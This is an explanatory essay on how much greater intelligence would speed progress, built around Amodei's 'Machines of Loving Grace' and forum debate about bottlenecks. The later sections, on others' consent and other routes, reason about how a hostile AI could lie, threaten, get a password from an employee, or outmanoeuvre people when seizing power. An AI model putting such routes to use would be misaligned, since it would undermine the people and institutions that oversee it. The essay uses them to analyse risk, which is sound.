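The time that experiments take is central to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies, and he asks how much this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed things up.

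Economists talk about the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning how much an extra worker or field adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks we should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability, including planning and creativity, but doesn't explicitly include patience or social skill.

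He lists five factors that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans
- physical laws

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, and researchers spend six of them thinking and four waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that thought a hundred times faster would finish in just over four years, and even infinitely fast thinking would save little more time. But if the system also chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, it would finish in about two years. Better judgement can therefore reduce the waiting that remains when thinking is fast, but only up to a point.

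Amodei expects powerful AI to make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, giving us 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He argues that greater intelligence would help biology a lot, since a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another piece of evidence is that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

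The CRISPR example is good evidence that people miss things for reasons other than a shortage of experiments. The tenfold figure is still a guess, as Amodei says, and he runs a company that sells AI. The neglected CRISPR idea turned out to be valuable, but we don't know how many equally promising ideas would have wasted a laboratory's time.

Trials on patients seem hardest to speed up, but even their length partly depends on earlier decisions. Amodei notes that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge number of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But testing whether a drug against ageing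 extends lifespan could take decades unless somebody finds a reliable early sign of the effect.

Missing data can stop progress. Amodei says particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligence might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Even perfect data has limited value for any one decision, as Rosa's perfect weather forecast did.

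How quickly the returns fall depends on whether good decisions can replace the other factors. Suppose a laboratory's output is

2KI / (K + I)

where K is its equipment and I is the quality of its decisions. If both are 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 gives about 1.8, raising it to 100 gives 1.98, and no amount of intelligence gets it above 2. If output were √(K × I) instead, an I of 100 would give 10 and there would be no ceiling. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for a mind far beyond ours, and the answer surely differs between mathematics and medicine.

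K need not stay fixed in either formula. If the laboratory used its good decisions to raise money and buy ten times as much equipment, the first formula would give about 18 when I is 100. Amodei expects something like this, with other factors limiting intelligence at first but more and more ways around them being found over time. An estimate of what a superintelligence could do in its first month may therefore be a very poor guide to what it could do in its tenth year.

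### Other people's consent

Amodei's fourth factor covers laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which can limit how much a better design helps. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of inventions that work well technically but have had much less effect than they could have, because of regulations or misplaced fears.

Amodei is describing an AI system that respects these constraints. A system willing to lie, steal or threaten could ignore some of them, and he says that in that case we are back to talking about risks. So these constraints limit a hostile system much less than an obedient one. But even a hostile system would need people to do things it couldn't do itself, and if power rests on authority and trust, as Patel argues, some of those people would be hard to replace.

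Better persuasion can help a great deal when several people have to agree. Suppose a plan needs the consent of five officials, who decide independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. Raising each official's chance to 90 per cent raises the plan's to 59 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent raises the plan's to 95 per cent. Fairly small improvements in skill therefore produce large gains. But if one of the five will never agree, the plan always fails, and getting better at persuading the other four doesn't help.

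An agent would then have to find a plan that doesn't need the judge, such as waiting until she retires or moving the business to another country. Trust also takes time to earn, as it did for Rosa, although a fraudster can fake a good record or use someone else's name.

### Other routes and other players

A limit on one way of reaching a goal may not matter if there is another way. An AI system that couldn't break a bank's encryption could ask an employee for the password. To show that a system can't reach a goal, a critic has to rule out every way of reaching it, including ways nobody has thought of.

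*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made it impossible to plan well enough to achieve much, human beings couldn't achieve much either. For the objection from chaos to apply only to machines, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, without ruling out the further human progress that most of us expect.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks chaos settles the question, but it doesn't establish that the returns are large, because unexplored routes may be slow, expensive or impossible. The argument that "there is probably some way" is also much stronger for science, where one success is enough and failures do little harm, than for seizing power, where a failed attempt warns everyone else.

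In a conflict, both sides face the same limits. If neither general can forecast the weather beyond two weeks, the better one can still win by preparing for both rain and sun. No chess program can calculate every game to the end, but to beat a person, the program Leela only has to see further ahead than they do. The value of better decisions in a contest depends on how much better they are than the opponent's, and one side can be much better than the other even when the task is far too hard for anyone to do perfectly.

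The same limit can affect two sides differently. A newcomer may need a loan, a licence and a reliable supplier, all before the money runs out, while an established rival may only need things to stay as they are. Delays and uncertainty then hurt the newcomer more. But uncertainty helps the newcomer if the rival has to guard a hundred offices and the newcomer has to get into only one.

### What Amodei expects beyond the human level

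Amodei expects that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but he adds in a footnote that the effect will be smaller than people might think because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. Readers of the forum LessWrong have argued about how much he is conceding.

One reader complained that Amodei seems to imagine five to ten years with a million AIs only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, and saw no argument that progress would stop there. Someone replying in the discussion of *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* took the footnote to mean that Amodei thinks much smarter systems may well exist but wouldn't accomplish much more. The person replying disagreed, and didn't see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks.

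In another exchange, a writer insisted that Amodei's "country of geniuses" isn't what people mean by superintelligence, and that he doesn't believe in real superintelligence. Someone replied that the disagreement could be about how intelligent a machine can become, how strongly the world resists change, or whether very intelligent systems could change the world radically but would choose not to. The person who replied guessed that Amodei and the writer differ mainly on how strongly the world resists change.

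That guess fits the essay well. Amodei never says that intelligence stops near the human level, and he says that AI will continue to get smarter quickly. He expects falling returns, but a century of progress in biology in a decade would still be a large return, and he accepts that intelligence will keep finding ways around the obstacles. His critics are right that he doesn't show how fast the returns fall. The footnote is also about the speed of scientific progress, so we can infer little from it about what he would expect in a conflict, where a modest lead might be enough to win.

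In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI and says this is the level that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Someone who agreed with him about the returns to intelligence beyond that level would still have reason to worry before anyone built a machine far more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner.
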